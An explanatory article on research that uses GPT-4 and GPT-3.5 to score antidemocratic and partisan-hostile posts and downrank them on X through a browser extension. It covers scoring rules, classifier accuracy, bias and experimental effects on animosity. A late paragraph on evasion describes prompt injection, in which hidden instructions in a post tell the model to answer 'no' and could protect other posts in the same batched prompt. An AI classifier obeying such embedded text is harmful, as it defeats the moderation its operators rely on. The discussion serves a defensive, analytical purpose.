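The post calls every voter for the other party a traitor, which is both name-calling and exaggeration. Those two features alone raise the ratings for animosity, cooperation and distrust to 3, although the post doesn't mention the parties working together or people in general. They also raise the rating for violence to 2, although the post doesn't call for violence. The refusal to accept an election result counts as support for an undemocratic practice.

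Two of the ratings involve a guess, because the rules don't cover every combination. For undemocratic candidates, they give no rating for a post that calls people names but supports no such candidate, so the table uses 1, the rating for an absent attitude. For social distance, the post has two of the three features, and 2 seems the closest fit.

Emotion or exaggeration counts towards all eight attitudes, so a complaint with no partisan content can score worse than a calm proposal to overturn an election. In another invented post, a commuter writes: "The bridge is closed AGAIN! I'll be stuck here until I die!" Because this is an exaggeration, a literal reading of the rules gives it 2 on six attitudes and 1 on the other two, for a total of 14. In a second post, somebody writes: "I respect my neighbours who vote for the other party. But if they win on Tuesday, our governor should decline to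 certify the result." This post contains no name-calling or exaggeration, so it gets 1 on most attitudes. The rules include no rating for calm support of an undemocratic practice, but whichever number a rater picks, the total is between 9 and 11.

Trained raters would probably use common sense in such cases, but the rules still partly bring back the confusion between incivility and partisan animosity that a survey-based definition should avoid.

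#### The same rules as prompts

Jia and colleagues then turned the codebook into eight prompts for GPT-4, one for each attitude. Each prompt contains the definition of the attitude, the features to look for, the rules for choosing 1, 2 or 3, and a request for a rating with a reason. The prompts include no rated posts as examples (zero-shot prompting). The researchers used 205 of the 405 posts to improve the wording of the prompts and tested them on the other 200, where GPT-4's totals correlated with the human raters' totals at 0.75.

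Jia and colleagues' downranking feed showed participants 60 political posts in order of their total scores, with the lowest at the top. Predicted engagement did not affect the order. This method works for a prepared feed because the researchers can score the posts in advance. On a live feed, the software has to score posts the team has never seen while the user waits.

### Eight yes-or-no questions

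Piccardi and colleagues simplified the scoring for use on X by having the model answer yes or no for each attitude instead of giving a three-point rating. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4, because it balanced speed and accuracy well.

#### Finding the political posts

Most posts on X aren't about politics, and sending every post to GPT-3.5 would take time and money. So a smaller language model, RoBERTa, which the researchers ran on their own server, first selects the political posts. It uses the Pew Research Center's broad definition of political content, which covers officials and activists, social issues, news and current events.

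To train this filter, the researchers recreated the chronological feeds of 300 Twitter users. To choose them, they sorted users into six groups by which members of Congress they followed, removed likely bots and picked 50 people from each group. GPT-4 labelled 50,000 posts from these feeds, 34.2% of them as political. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 45,000 of the posts to reproduce GPT-4's labels. This technique, called distillation, gives a small model much of a large model's skill at one narrow task.

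In a test on 300 posts that people had also judged, the filter found about 90% of the political ones. The rest would not have reached GPT-3.5, so they would have stayed where they were in the feed even if they were hostile.

#### Asking and counting

For each attitude, the server sends GPT-3.5 a prompt with a question, a definition and a list of up to ten posts. The question for partisan animosity, for example, is whether the messages express "dislike for opposing partisans". Some prompts also include examples. The one on undemocratic practices lists closing polling stations in areas that support opponents, attacking the independence of judges and undermining the free press. The model returns a yes or no for each post.

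The number of yes answers is the post's AAPA score, from 0 to 8. A post with a score of at least 4 counts as an AAPA post, and only AAPA posts move down.

A reasonable reader might answer the eight questions about the invented post as follows:

- **Partisan animosity: yes.** The post calls the other party's voters traitors.
- **Undemocratic practices: yes.** It urges people to reject an election result.
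- **Partisan violence: no.** It neither threatens anyone nor supports violence.
- **Undemocratic candidates: no.** It doesn't mention a candidate.
- **Opposition to cooperation: no.** It says nothing about the parties working together.
- **Social distrust: no.** It attacks one party's voters, not people in general.
- **Social distance: yes.** The writer refuses to have those voters in the house.
- **Biased evaluation of facts: yes.** The prompt includes posts that discuss a controversial issue from a political stance.

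The post scores 4, just enough to move it down. Under Jia and colleagues' rules, it scored 20 out of 24. Most of the difference comes from the scores for cooperation and distrust, where name-calling no longer counts by itself. GPT-3.5 might answer differently from a careful reader, and a single changed answer could keep the post from moving down.

The yes-or-no questions work better for the commuter's complaint, which scores 0. But the calm proposal to overturn an election probably gets only two yes answers, for undemocratic practices and biased evaluation of facts, so it stays in place in the feed.

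#### What a score of four can mean

The score is the number of kinds of hostility a post contains, regardless of how serious they are. A call for partisan violence and a one-sided argument about taxes each add one point. A post that clearly supported violence but expressed none of the other attitudes would score 1 and stay where it was. Someone who calls for violence against the other party will usually express dislike of that party too, but the scoring does not guarantee that such a post will move.

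The attitudes also tend to occur together. When Piccardi and colleagues looked at the posts that X recommended to participants, they found three groups:

- partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts;
- support for undemocratic practices, for partisan violence and for undemocratic candidates;
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation, by itself.

A post must express at least four of the attitudes to count as AAPA. The animosity group contains four, so a post can move down without supporting anything undemocratic. The group about threats to democracy contains only three, so a post that expresses all three and no others does not count as AAPA. The three most common attitudes in participants' feeds were social distance, biased evaluation of facts and partisan animosity, all from the animosity group. Many of the posts that moved down therefore probably expressed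 contempt for the other side, although the label begins with "antidemocratic attitudes".

Most political posts still fall below the threshold. Before the reranking began, about 31% of the political posts in participants' feeds were AAPA posts. A one-sided argument about taxes might get a yes for biased evaluation of facts, but it would need three more yeses to be moved down the feed.

### Between X's server and the screen

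X did not take part in the experiment, so the researchers had to change the feed from outside. They did it with a browser extension, a small program that users add to a browser such as Chrome, and which can alter web pages before they appear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a practical guide for other researchers, describe the technique in detail. For a participant whose feed moves hostile posts down, it works like this:

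1. The participant opens the "For You" feed, and X's server sends a batch of about 35 posts, including five advertisements.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and forwards it to the researchers' server. Meanwhile, X's usual loading symbol keeps turning.
3. The researchers' server extracts the text of each post. If the post quotes another, the server adds the quoted text. If it links to an article, the server adds the title and description from the preview.
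4. RoBERTa selects the political posts, and GPT-3.5 answers the eight questions about each of them.
5. The server counts the yes answers, takes out the AAPA posts and returns the rest of the batch in X's original order.
6. The server stores the AAPA posts and puts each one back when the participant has scrolled far enough to reach its new position.

The scoring uses only text. A hostile picture with a harmless caption would therefore get a low score.

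The researchers' extension intercepts the feed data before the browser draws the page. Extensions more commonly rearrange the page afterward, but the data arrives from X in an orderly format that is easier to edit. Intercepting it also let the researchers record likes and reposts as the browser reported them to X. However, this approach reduces participants' privacy, because the text of political posts in their feeds goes to the researchers' server and then to OpenAI. Participants had to consent before installing the extension.

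#### Saving time

The whole process delayed the feed by about three seconds, but only when participants first opened it, because X loads later batches in the background while people are still reading. In their guide, Piccardi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tolerate waits of up to two seconds well and become noticeably less happy after four. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay in the final survey.

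The first of three measures that kept the delay short was to send posts to GPT-3.5 in groups. About a third of the posts that participants saw were political, so a batch of 30 posts contains about ten to score. Asking eight questions about each post separately would take 80 requests. Putting all ten posts in each prompt reduces this to eight requests, one per question, which the server sends at the same time.

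Popular posts appear in many people's feeds, so the server caches each post's score in a database and reuses it when the same text appears again, which saves further requests.

The server waits up to eight seconds for GPT-3.5 to answer. If the reply takes longer, the server records the delay and treats the attitude as absent. Since one prompt can cover ten posts, a single slow reply can lower the scores of several posts by a point each. The invented post has exactly four yes answers, so if the reply about social distance came too late, its score would fall to 3 and it would stay in place. Such errors can only lower a score, so they make the intervention slightly weaker but never move down a post that should have stayed in place.

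The control group's feeds went through the same steps, including the scoring, but the server returned the posts in their original order. Participants in both groups waited equally long, so the delay cannot explain any difference between the groups.

#### What an extension cannot do

An extension can only work with the posts that X has already chosen. That is enough for moving hostile posts down, but it makes moving them up much harder, because the researchers cannot search all the posts X could show a user. In a parallel experiment that increased exposure, Piccardi and colleagues instead drew on posts that X had recommended within the past 24 hours to other participants of the same political leaning. They picked one at random from the 100 with the highest scores and inserted it at a random position in the participant's feed. This increased participants' exposure to AAPA posts by only 23.1%,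 a much smaller change than downranking achieved.

The technique also works only in a desktop browser, so the researchers asked participants to use X's website during the study. Because it changes individual feeds, it can't show how people would write or share if everyone's feed changed at once.

The main advantage for researchers is independence from the platforms. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the experiment, told Stanford University (2025) that until now "only the platforms had the ability to understand and shape" their algorithms. The approach can also serve other aims. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), a study of how a post's rank affects the attention it gets, Kolluri and colleagues used language models to let people reorder their own feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

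### How far a post falls

An extension can move every hostile post by the same distance, for example 100 places, or move some posts further than others. Piccardi and colleagues chose a distance that depends on the post's position and its score. In the 2024 version of their paper, they give the penalty as

offset = position × score × 10

The offset is the number of places a post moves down. Suppose X places the invented post third in the feed. With a score of 4, its offset is 3 × 4 × 10 = 120, and it moves from position 3 to position 123. If GPT-3.5 had also output "yes" for social distrust, the score would be 5, the offset 150 and the new position 153. With a score of 3, the post would not move, because the penalty applies only to AAPA posts.

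The table shows the new position for some other cases.

| Original position | Score of 4 | Score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 81 |
| 3 | 123 | 243 |
| 10 | 410 | 810 |
| 30 | 1,230 | 2,430 |

These numbers assume that the count starts at 1. If it started at 0, as it often does in computer code, the top post would have an offset of 0 and stay at the top however high its score. The formula also doesn't specify whether the count restarts with each batch. If it does, the third post in the second batch has position 3, and with a score of 4 it moves down 120 places. If the count continues through the session, that post has a position in the thirties and moves down more than 1,200 places.

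Even the smallest offset, 40 places, moves a post out of its original batch. Participants saw a median of 94 posts a day, so half of them would not reach the invented post at position 123 on a typical day. A reader would also have to scroll that far in one continuous session, because the server puts a post back only then. For someone who reads 50 posts and closes the page, moving the post to position 123 has the same effect as removing it. The software moved an average of 85.4 posts per participant per day, but the median was 22, because a few heavy users loaded far more posts than the rest.

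Piccardi and colleagues say they included the score so that people would have to make more effort to reach the worst posts. It has that effect when two posts start from the same position, but position generally affects the offset far more than score does. Among AAPA posts, the score can at most double the offset, while the position can multiply it by 30 or more within a single batch. A post with the maximum score of 8 moves from the top of the feed to position 81. A post that barely qualifies, with a score of 4, moves from position 10 to position 410, so the more hostile post would reappear long before the milder one. If the offset were the score times a constant, the more hostile post would always move further.

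The researchers had no access to X's engagement scores, so they had to work with posts' positions in the feed. A platform could build the penalty into its own ranking and make it much gentler, for example by giving AAPA posts the same 0.75 multiplier that X applies to posts from accounts the user does not follow. In the earlier example with X's 2023 weights, this would lower the "traitors" post's score from 0.33 to about 0.25. The post would drop just below the bridge photograph, but most users would probably still see it.

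## How accurate and even-handed are the scores?

If the scores are inaccurate, the feed will downrank the wrong posts. Researchers check whether scores are reliable, meaning that different raters give the same post about the same score, and valid, meaning that a high score indicates a post that is hostile in the intended sense. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, two raters who both count swear words will give very similar scores, but those scores measure rudeness rather than partisan animosity.

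### How well people agree with each other

Before they tested any model, Jia and colleagues checked how closely their two human raters agreed on the 405 Facebook posts. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that random ratings would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as much as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less than that. For the total score it was 0.895, so the raters disagreed about a tenth as much as they would have by chance. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones.

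This is a strong result, but the two raters had written the codebook themselves. Their agreement shows that people who know the rules well can apply them consistently. It doesn't show that people new to the rules would, or that a Democrat and a Republican would rate an attack on either party the same way. People's judgments of whether an online comment needs moderating depend on their attitudes and their experience of online discussion, so a larger, politically mixed panel would probably agree less.

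### How well the models agree with people

The correlation of 0.75 between GPT-4's totals and the human totals is Spearman's rho, which is 1 if GPT-4 and the people ranked the posts in exactly the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Alpha for the totals was 0.78, and GPT-4's total differed from the human total by an average of 1.2 points on the scale from 8 to 24.

Jia and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, using the same posts and prompts. The table shows alpha for each attitude.

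| Attitude | Two people | GPT-4 and people | GPT-3.5 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Undemocratic practices | 0.80 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Partisan violence | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Undemocratic candidates | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Opposition to cooperation | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Social distrust | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Social distance | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
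| Biased evaluation of facts | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| **Total score** | **0.90** | **0.78** | **0.76** |

In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues write that the classifier labels posts "as accurately as trained annotators agree with each other", but the table does not quite support this. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other on the total score and on every attitude except partisan violence. GPT-3.5 agreed with them less on all eight attitudes. Both models are good at telling very hostile posts from harmless ones, but much less reliable on particular attitudes.

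The figures for undemocratic practices and candidates are low partly because these attitudes are rare. The human raters found each one absent in 99% of the 200 test posts, which leaves about two posts for testing whether a model recognises it. But GPT-4 also gave many false positives. Its rating for undemocratic practices matched the human one on only 145 posts (72.5%). The human raters found support for undemocratic practices in at most two of the other 55, so GPT-4 rated at least 53 posts as showing some support where the human raters found none. GPT-4 may have applied the codebook's rule about name-calling and emotion more strictly than the people who wrote it.

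Simple accuracy, the percentage of ratings that match, hides such problems. *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023), a comparison of ChatGPT with open-source models, warns that accuracy is usually inflated when one answer is much more common than the others. GPT-4 matched the human rating 81.5% of the time, averaged over the eight attitudes. But people gave a rating of 1 in 79.2% of cases, so a program that always answered 1 would have done almost as well.

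Researchers therefore also report the F1 score, which combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of the posts a classifier flags that people would flag too. Recall is the share of the posts people would flag that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that never flags anything has a recall of 0 and therefore an F1 of 0 for the flagged category. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.58 across the attitudes, far below its accuracy. GPT-3.5's F1 averaged 0.62.

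Later models should do better, though this isn't guaranteed. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) found that GPT-4 beat human experts at identifying a politician's party from a single message. That task has a factual answer, whereas hostility is partly a matter of judgement. *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance on Complex Social Media* (Green, Shea and colleagues, 2025) tested a subtler task, sorting the ways people object to problematic posts. GPT-4 did better on it than both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

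### From Facebook to X

The classifier that ran on X used a different model and different prompts from the one that Jia and colleagues tested. Unlike that one, it gave yes-or-no answers and took up to ten posts at a time. It also scored posts from a different platform, during an election campaign. The retest with GPT-3.5 covers only the change of model, and the 2024 version of the paper relies on the earlier study for the rest. The data that Piccardi and colleagues released with the *Science* version include survey answers, engagement records and daily averages of exposure, but no human-labeled posts that others could use to check the classifier.

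The cut-off makes this gap more important. Jia and colleagues sorted their feed by total score, so a correlation between rankings was the right test. On X, a post moved only if it scored at least 4, and a good ranking does not guarantee that the right posts reach 4. If a model scored every post one point too low, rho would stay the same, but every post that should have scored exactly 4 would stay in place. Most language models make this kind of error when they rate populism in political speeches. They put the speeches in the right order but score the low ones too high and the high ones too low. The most useful test would be to have people from both parties label a random sample of political posts from X, then report precision and recall at the cut-off.

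Piccardi and colleagues did run such a test on RoBERTa, the smaller model that selects political posts. Three paid raters labelled each of 300 posts, and the majority decided. Precision was 0.921 and recall 0.905, so

F1 = 2 × 0.921 × 0.905 ÷ (0.921 + 0.905) = 0.913

This is a good result, but it shows only that the filter recognises politics. It says nothing about whether GPT-3.5 recognises hostility.

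Scoring errors also affect how to interpret the 91.2% cut in exposure, because the researchers used the same classifier to move hostile posts and to count them. If the classifier found, say, 70% of the posts that people would call hostile, the true cut would be about 0.70 × 91.2% = 64%. The experiment is still valid despite misclassified posts, because participants were randomly assigned to the altered feed. But its results describe the effect of moving the posts that this classifier flagged, which may differ slightly from the effect of moving hostile posts.

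### Posts that are hard to classify

Some posts contain hostile words without being hostile, and others attack a party for good reason. The invented examples below show where the prompts could lead to scoring mistakes.

GPT-3.5 may score a post that reports a threat as if it made the threat. For example, a journalist might write "Our local candidate received this last night" above a quoted post that reads "We know where you live, traitor." The model gets both texts as one message, with only the label "Quoting:" between them. If it gives the threat more weight than the label, it may answer yes for partisan violence, partisan animosity and social distance. One more yes would downrank the journalist's post. Links to news reports raise a similar problem, since the headline counts as part of the post's text.

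The classifier can misread sarcasm because its only input is the text of the post. For example, someone might write, "Great idea, let's close every polling station where the other side might win. Democracy saved!" The literal wording supports an undemocratic practice that the writer means to condemn. A reader who knows the writer's politics will rarely get this wrong.

Accurate criticism can score as partisan animosity. Suppose a governor has ignored a court ruling, and a voter writes: "The governor's party has broken the law to stay in power. Its supporters are excusing it, and we shouldn't work with any of them until they stop." The post gets four yes answers because it expresses dislike of the other party's supporters, opposes cooperation, takes a political stance on a controversial issue, and may increase distance between the parties. Yet it defends the courts, and its central claim is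 true. None of the prompts includes an instruction to check whether an accusation is accurate. Jia and colleagues recognise the danger, noting that anger can be appropriate in the face of injustice and that protest is a critical part of politics. They suggest balancing several values, so that a feed isn't ranked solely to reduce animosity.

The prompt for biased evaluation of facts goes beyond its own definition by adding that such posts may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance". That describes most political opinion. A nurse's post arguing for more public spending on hospitals can be labeled as biased without denying any fact. Confusing one-sided argument with biased evaluation of facts may help explain why GPT-4 matched the human ratings on only 56% of posts for this attitude, its lowest accuracy.

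If almost every opinionated post gets this point, such a post needs only three more points to be downranked, while a neutral post needs four. The researchers could remove this difference by giving the point only to posts that reject well-established facts.

### Adding up answers that overlap

A sum of eight answers works best when each answer adds new information. If the errors are also independent, they partly cancel out. Suppose GPT-3.5 detects an attitude in 90% of the posts that express it and wrongly detects it in 5% of the posts that don't. The table shows how often a post would then score at least 4.

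| Attitudes the post really expresses | Chance of a score of 4 or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 6 | 99% |

With these hypothetical percentages, most errors would affect posts near the cut-off, and clearly hostile or clearly harmless posts would nearly always get the right treatment.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. As the previous section described, partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to occur together. If a model misclassifies a sarcastic insult as sincere, it may therefore mark all four as present and score a harmless post 4 instead of 0.

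The overlap is partly in the wording. The prompt for social distance mentions terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice, which also suggest partisan animosity. In Jia and colleagues' version, the prompts for social distrust and opposition to cooperation list the same two features and the same scoring rule, so a rater who followed them literally would always give both attitudes the same rating. But GPT-4 matched the human raters on 89% of posts for cooperation and 79% for distrust, so the people, the model or both must also have considered the names and definitions of the attitudes.

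Because of the overlap, the total gives dislike of the other party more weight than its one item out of eight suggests. It isn't clear that this is the best weighting. In an exploratory analysis that allowed for how participants felt at the start, Piccardi and colleagues found that posts expressing three attitudes predicted colder feelings towards the other party at the end of the experiment: partisan animosity, biased evaluation of facts and opposition to cooperation. The largest estimate was for opposition to cooperation, which belongs to none of the overlapping groups and can add only one point to the total. That estimate is very imprecise. If all the political posts someone saw opposed cooperation, the predicted drop in warmth would be anywhere from 4 to 27 degrees. The analysis also cannot show that the posts caused the colder feelings, since X may show more such posts to people who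 are already becoming more hostile.

Lowering the cut-off from 4 to 3 would catch more hostile posts but also more news reports and ordinary arguments, and raising it to 5 would catch fewer of both. Human labels for posts from X would show how many errors of each kind to expect, but whoever has the authority to set the cut-off would still have to decide which errors are worse.

### Does the classifier treat both parties alike?

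Before the feeds changed, the classifier flagged 34.25% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.54% of those in Democrats' feeds. The rate for Republicans was 5.7 percentage points, or a fifth, higher. This could be because the classifier is biased against Republicans or because their feeds contain more hostility, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which.

The rates are for the posts people received, not the posts they wrote. A Republican's feed can include Democrats' attacks on Republicans, particularly if X promotes posts that draw angry replies. Even if every flagged post had come from the reader's own side, the rates would still depend on both the true amount of hostility and the classifier's mistakes. The table shows three hypothetical cases that all produce roughly the observed figures. In each case, 29% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds are hostile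 and the classifier makes no mistakes on those feeds.

| Truly hostile posts in Republicans' feeds | Mistakes in Republicans' feeds | Flagged posts in Republicans' feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | None | 34% |
| 29% | Flags 7% of harmless posts | 34% |
| 40% | Misses 15% of hostile posts | 34% |

In the first case the classifier is fair. In the second it is too harsh on the posts Republicans see, and in the third it is too lenient. Equal rates would not prove fairness either, because a biased classifier could hide a real difference.

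To check whether the scores are even-handed, researchers would need human labels for posts that attack each party, and would have to compare the classifier's false alarms and misses for the two groups. Pew Research Center (2025) did something similar when it used a model to label opinions about politicians in posts by news influencers. It reported results separately for each politician, so readers can see whether the model labels posts about one side less accurately. For posts about Joe Biden, the model gave the same label as human annotators (supportive, critical or no opinion) 77% of the time. When Pew counted only confusions between support and criticism as errors, agreement rose to 99%. The model therefore rarely confused support with criticism, but its labels often differed from the annotators' on whether a post expressed an opinion at all.

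An easier test is to swap the party names in a post and score it again. "Republicans are traitors" and "Democrats are traitors" should get the same scores. A model could pass this test and still be biased, because each side has its own slang, heroes and favourite insults. Jia and colleagues warn that a model that interprets one community's language poorly may miss antidemocratic posts from that community. Such a model can also misclassify the community's harmless jokes as threats.

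Even with equal error rates, one side could lose more reach than the other. If one party's supporters post more hostile material in a given month, a perfectly accurate classifier will move down more of their posts.

### Toxicity and bridging scores

The best-known alternative is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives several scores to each comment sent by other companies' software. Discourse, which makes forum software, says in its Perspective plugin guide that people trained the original model by rating internet comments from very toxic to very healthy. Tests on American and British tweets about immigration confirmed that toxicity classifiers mainly detect rudeness and give profanity and insults the highest scores.

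Perspective later added scores for more than a dozen other qualities, both good and bad. Stray and colleagues used these in two of the five feeds they tested on Facebook, Reddit and X. One feed ranked posts by the average of their "bridging" scores, for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other subtracted the average of the negative scores, for qualities such as insult, moral outrage and alienation:

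score = average of bridging scores − average of negative scores

Suppose the previous section's calm proposal to overturn an election averages 0.5 for bridging, because it gives reasons and expresses respect for neighbours, and 0.1 for the negative qualities, for a score of 0.4. An angry post that demands an honest count might average 0.2 and 0.5, for a score of −0.3. These numbers are invented, but they show how a feed that rewards tone could rank a proposal to overturn an election above a demand for an honest count. AAPA scoring is less prone to this because it includes separate questions about undemocratic practices, although the calm post would probably still score too low to be downranked.

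Stray and colleagues chose the Perspective feeds partly because they only reorder posts and because researchers have often used similar classifiers. Jigsaw helped fund those two feeds.

Researchers who want to repeat the work with Perspective have until 31 December 2026, when the tool will close, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. One reason it gives for the closure is that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI in general has become more capable. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for several fields of research. Studies that depend on a commercial language model run the same risk, since its owner can change or withdraw it. Researchers can help by publishing human-labelled posts, which let others test a replacement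 against the same standard.

### Pictures, other countries and evasion

Unlike the text-only classifier on X, many newer models can interpret images, but a picture's meaning often depends on its caption or on a joke that readers already know. Agreement figures for text would not apply to images, and scoring video while the user waits would take more time and computing power.

Other languages would also require new tests. Piccardi and colleagues trained their political filter only on English posts. Törnberg found that GPT-4 could identify politicians' parties in 11 countries, so language may not be the main obstacle. The definitions are harder to transfer because they assume that the writer supports one party and opposes the other. In a country with six parties, a voter may like two, tolerate two and detest two. Refusing to cooperate also means something different where parties form coalitions,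 since a party may promise voters not to govern with an extremist rival in order to protect democracy. Researchers would need to rewrite the questions with people who know the country's politics.

The experiment was also an unusually easy test, because the classifier affected only a few hundred participants' feeds and people writing on X had no reason to evade it. If a platform used the scores in everyone's feeds, writers who lost reach could replace "traitors" with a nickname their followers understand, or put the insult in a picture. The classifier would then miss more posts over time, probably starting with those from the most determined writers.

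Writers could also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model inside a post. Jia and colleagues list this among the risks of using language models to rank feeds. The classifier on X scored up to ten posts in one prompt, so an instruction to answer "no" to everything might protect the other posts in the prompt too. Scoring suspicious posts separately would reduce the danger but slow the feed down. A platform would also need people to label fresh samples of posts regularly, because accuracy measured before writers adapt is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards.

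## Does moving these posts down reduce dislike of the other party?

Researchers have tested moving these posts down on a mock feed and on participants' own X feeds. In both settings, people whose feeds moved hostile posts down felt warmer towards the other party afterwards than people whose feeds were ranked by engagement, by about five degrees on the mock feed and two on X. Chenyan Jia, Jeffrey Hancock and Michael Bernstein worked on both projects, so the two are not fully independent.

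### Sixty posts on a mock feed

Jia and colleagues ran their first experiment in March 2023, using ratings that two team members had given the posts by hand. They recruited Democrats and Republicans from a US online panel and analysed responses from 1,380 of them, after excluding people who failed an attention check or gave unusable answers. They randomly assigned each participant to one of seven groups. Six groups scrolled through 60 real political posts on PolitiFeed, a website built to look like a social media feed, for an average of about seven minutes. The seventh group saw no feed. Participants rated both parties on the feeling thermometer, and the researchers subtracted the rating of the other party from 100 to get an animosity score.

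Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions had the same effect. The differences are adjusted for participants' party, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages.

| Feed | What participants saw | Average animosity | Difference from engagement feed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Posts with the most likes, comments and shares first | 78.7 | – | – |
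| Balanced | A mix of liberal and conservative sources | 77.5 | −0.95 | 0.65 |
| Warning | Engagement order, with hostile posts blurred until clicked | 75.0 | −3.21 | 0.10 |
| Removal | Engagement order, with other posts in place of hostile ones | 74.4 | −4.48 | 0.04 |
| Chronological | Newest posts first | 73.6 | −4.82 | 0.02 |
| Downranking | Least hostile posts first | 73.3 | −4.97 | 0.02 |
| None | No posts | 70.1 | −8.07 | below 0.001 |

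Compared with the engagement feed, downranking the posts lowered animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and removing them lowered it by 0.20. The group that saw no feed had the lowest animosity, although the three-degree difference between it and the downranking group could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Downranking may therefore have prevented most of the harm of reading popular political posts, without making people friendlier than they were before they saw the feed.

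The paper doesn't make clear which posts the downranking feed contained. Each feed showed 60 posts from an inventory of 405. If every feed contained the same 60 posts, the order alone made the difference. If the downranking feed showed the 60 least hostile posts in the inventory, participants never saw the most hostile ones, and the feed worked much like removal.

#### Warnings and Republicans

Jia and colleagues report that warning labels backfired among conservatives. Republicans who saw the labels had an average animosity of 74.7, compared with 72.4 for Republicans with the engagement feed. Among Democrats, the average was lower with the labels, at 75.3 compared with 82.0. The researchers suspect that the labels seemed like censorship, since participants who saw them were much more likely to say that the site threatened free speech.

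The labels showed no sign of helping Republicans, but the evidence is too weak to say that they backfired. Each of these two groups contained only about 70 to 85 Republicans, so a gap of two degrees could easily arise by chance. The researchers' test for whether the feeds affected the two parties differently was not significant (p = 0.40).

The researchers had also predicted that the three feeds based on hostility scores would reduce support for undemocratic practices. None of them did.

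In an exploratory analysis, downranking had a statistically significant benefit among weak partisans but not among strong ones, though the estimates were close (0.29 and 0.22 standard deviations). The gap was larger when the posts were removed (0.42 and 0.14).

#### Twenty-one comparisons

With seven groups, there are 21 pairs to compare, so a few differences will probably look significant by luck. Jia and colleagues say they used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, but the p-values they report for this experiment match uncorrected ones. The 4.97-degree difference between downranking and engagement has a standard error (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 2.11, so its uncorrected p-value is about 0.02. Multiplying by 21 raises it to about 0.4, and multiplying by only the six comparisons in the preregistered hypothesis raises it to about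 0.11.

Of the differences from the engagement feed, only the one for seeing no feed would remain statistically significant after the full correction. By itself, this experiment would be weak evidence for downranking.

### The chronological feed did just as well

Jia and colleagues predicted that their feeds would produce less animosity than both the engagement feed and the chronological feed. But none of the three interventions (downranking, removal and warnings) did significantly better than the chronological feed. Downranking differed from it by 0.17 degrees (p = 0.94).

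The standard error of the difference between the two feeds is 2.31 degrees, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.7 degrees in favour of downranking to 4.4 degrees in favour of chronological order. The study could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one on X, so it does not prove that the two feeds are equally good.

The benefit over the engagement feed may have come from no longer putting the most popular political posts at the top. A platform could do that by sorting posts by date, without a language model. Jia and colleagues accept that engagement ranking may be the main danger and that platforms could consider chronological order. They see their method as an option for companies that want to keep choosing what users see.

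Neither comparison feed closely resembled a real platform's feed. On PolitiFeed, the researchers chose the posts instead of letting participants follow accounts, and sorting them by date probably scattered the hostile ones more or less at random. The engagement feed was simpler than a platform's because it counted how many people had reacted to a post, gave every kind of reaction equal weight, and made no prediction about the individual reader.

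It is therefore unclear whether chronological order would do as well on a real platform. One reason to doubt it is that Guess and colleagues, in a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, found no significant effect of switching to a chronological feed on affective polarisation.

### The same test with GPT-4's scores

In June 2023, Jia and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 558 new participants. One group saw the engagement feed, another saw the downranking feed based on human ratings, and a third saw a downranking feed based on GPT-4's ratings. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the human ratings and 69.3 with GPT-4's. The reductions were 0.27 and 0.25 standard deviations, almost the same as in March.

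The differences were significant (p = 0.02 and 0.036), and these p-values do appear to be corrected for multiple comparisons. The replication therefore makes up for much of the first experiment's statistical weakness. It also suggests that GPT-4's scoring errors mattered little for this purpose, at least on a set of posts most of which were easy to rate.

The researchers did not include a chronological feed this time, so the most awkward result from March remains untested. They again found clearer effects among weak partisans than among strong ones, but the groups were smaller, so the estimates were even less certain.

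### Ten days on X

PolitiFeed showed only political posts, and participants gave their ratings within minutes. On a real platform, political posts compete with sport, jokes and news from friends, and people have formed their opinions of the other party over years. Piccardi and colleagues tested whether downranking would still reduce partisan animosity under those conditions.

The researchers recruited participants between 7 July and 14 August 2024. It was an unusually tense summer, in which a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Each participant used X with their browser extension for ten days. For the first three days, the extension only recorded what the participant saw. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of the treatment groups. Participants answered one survey before the experiment and another the day after it ended.

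The project consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, which 727 people completed, the extension moved AAPA posts down the feed. In the other, which 529 people completed, the extension added AAPA posts.

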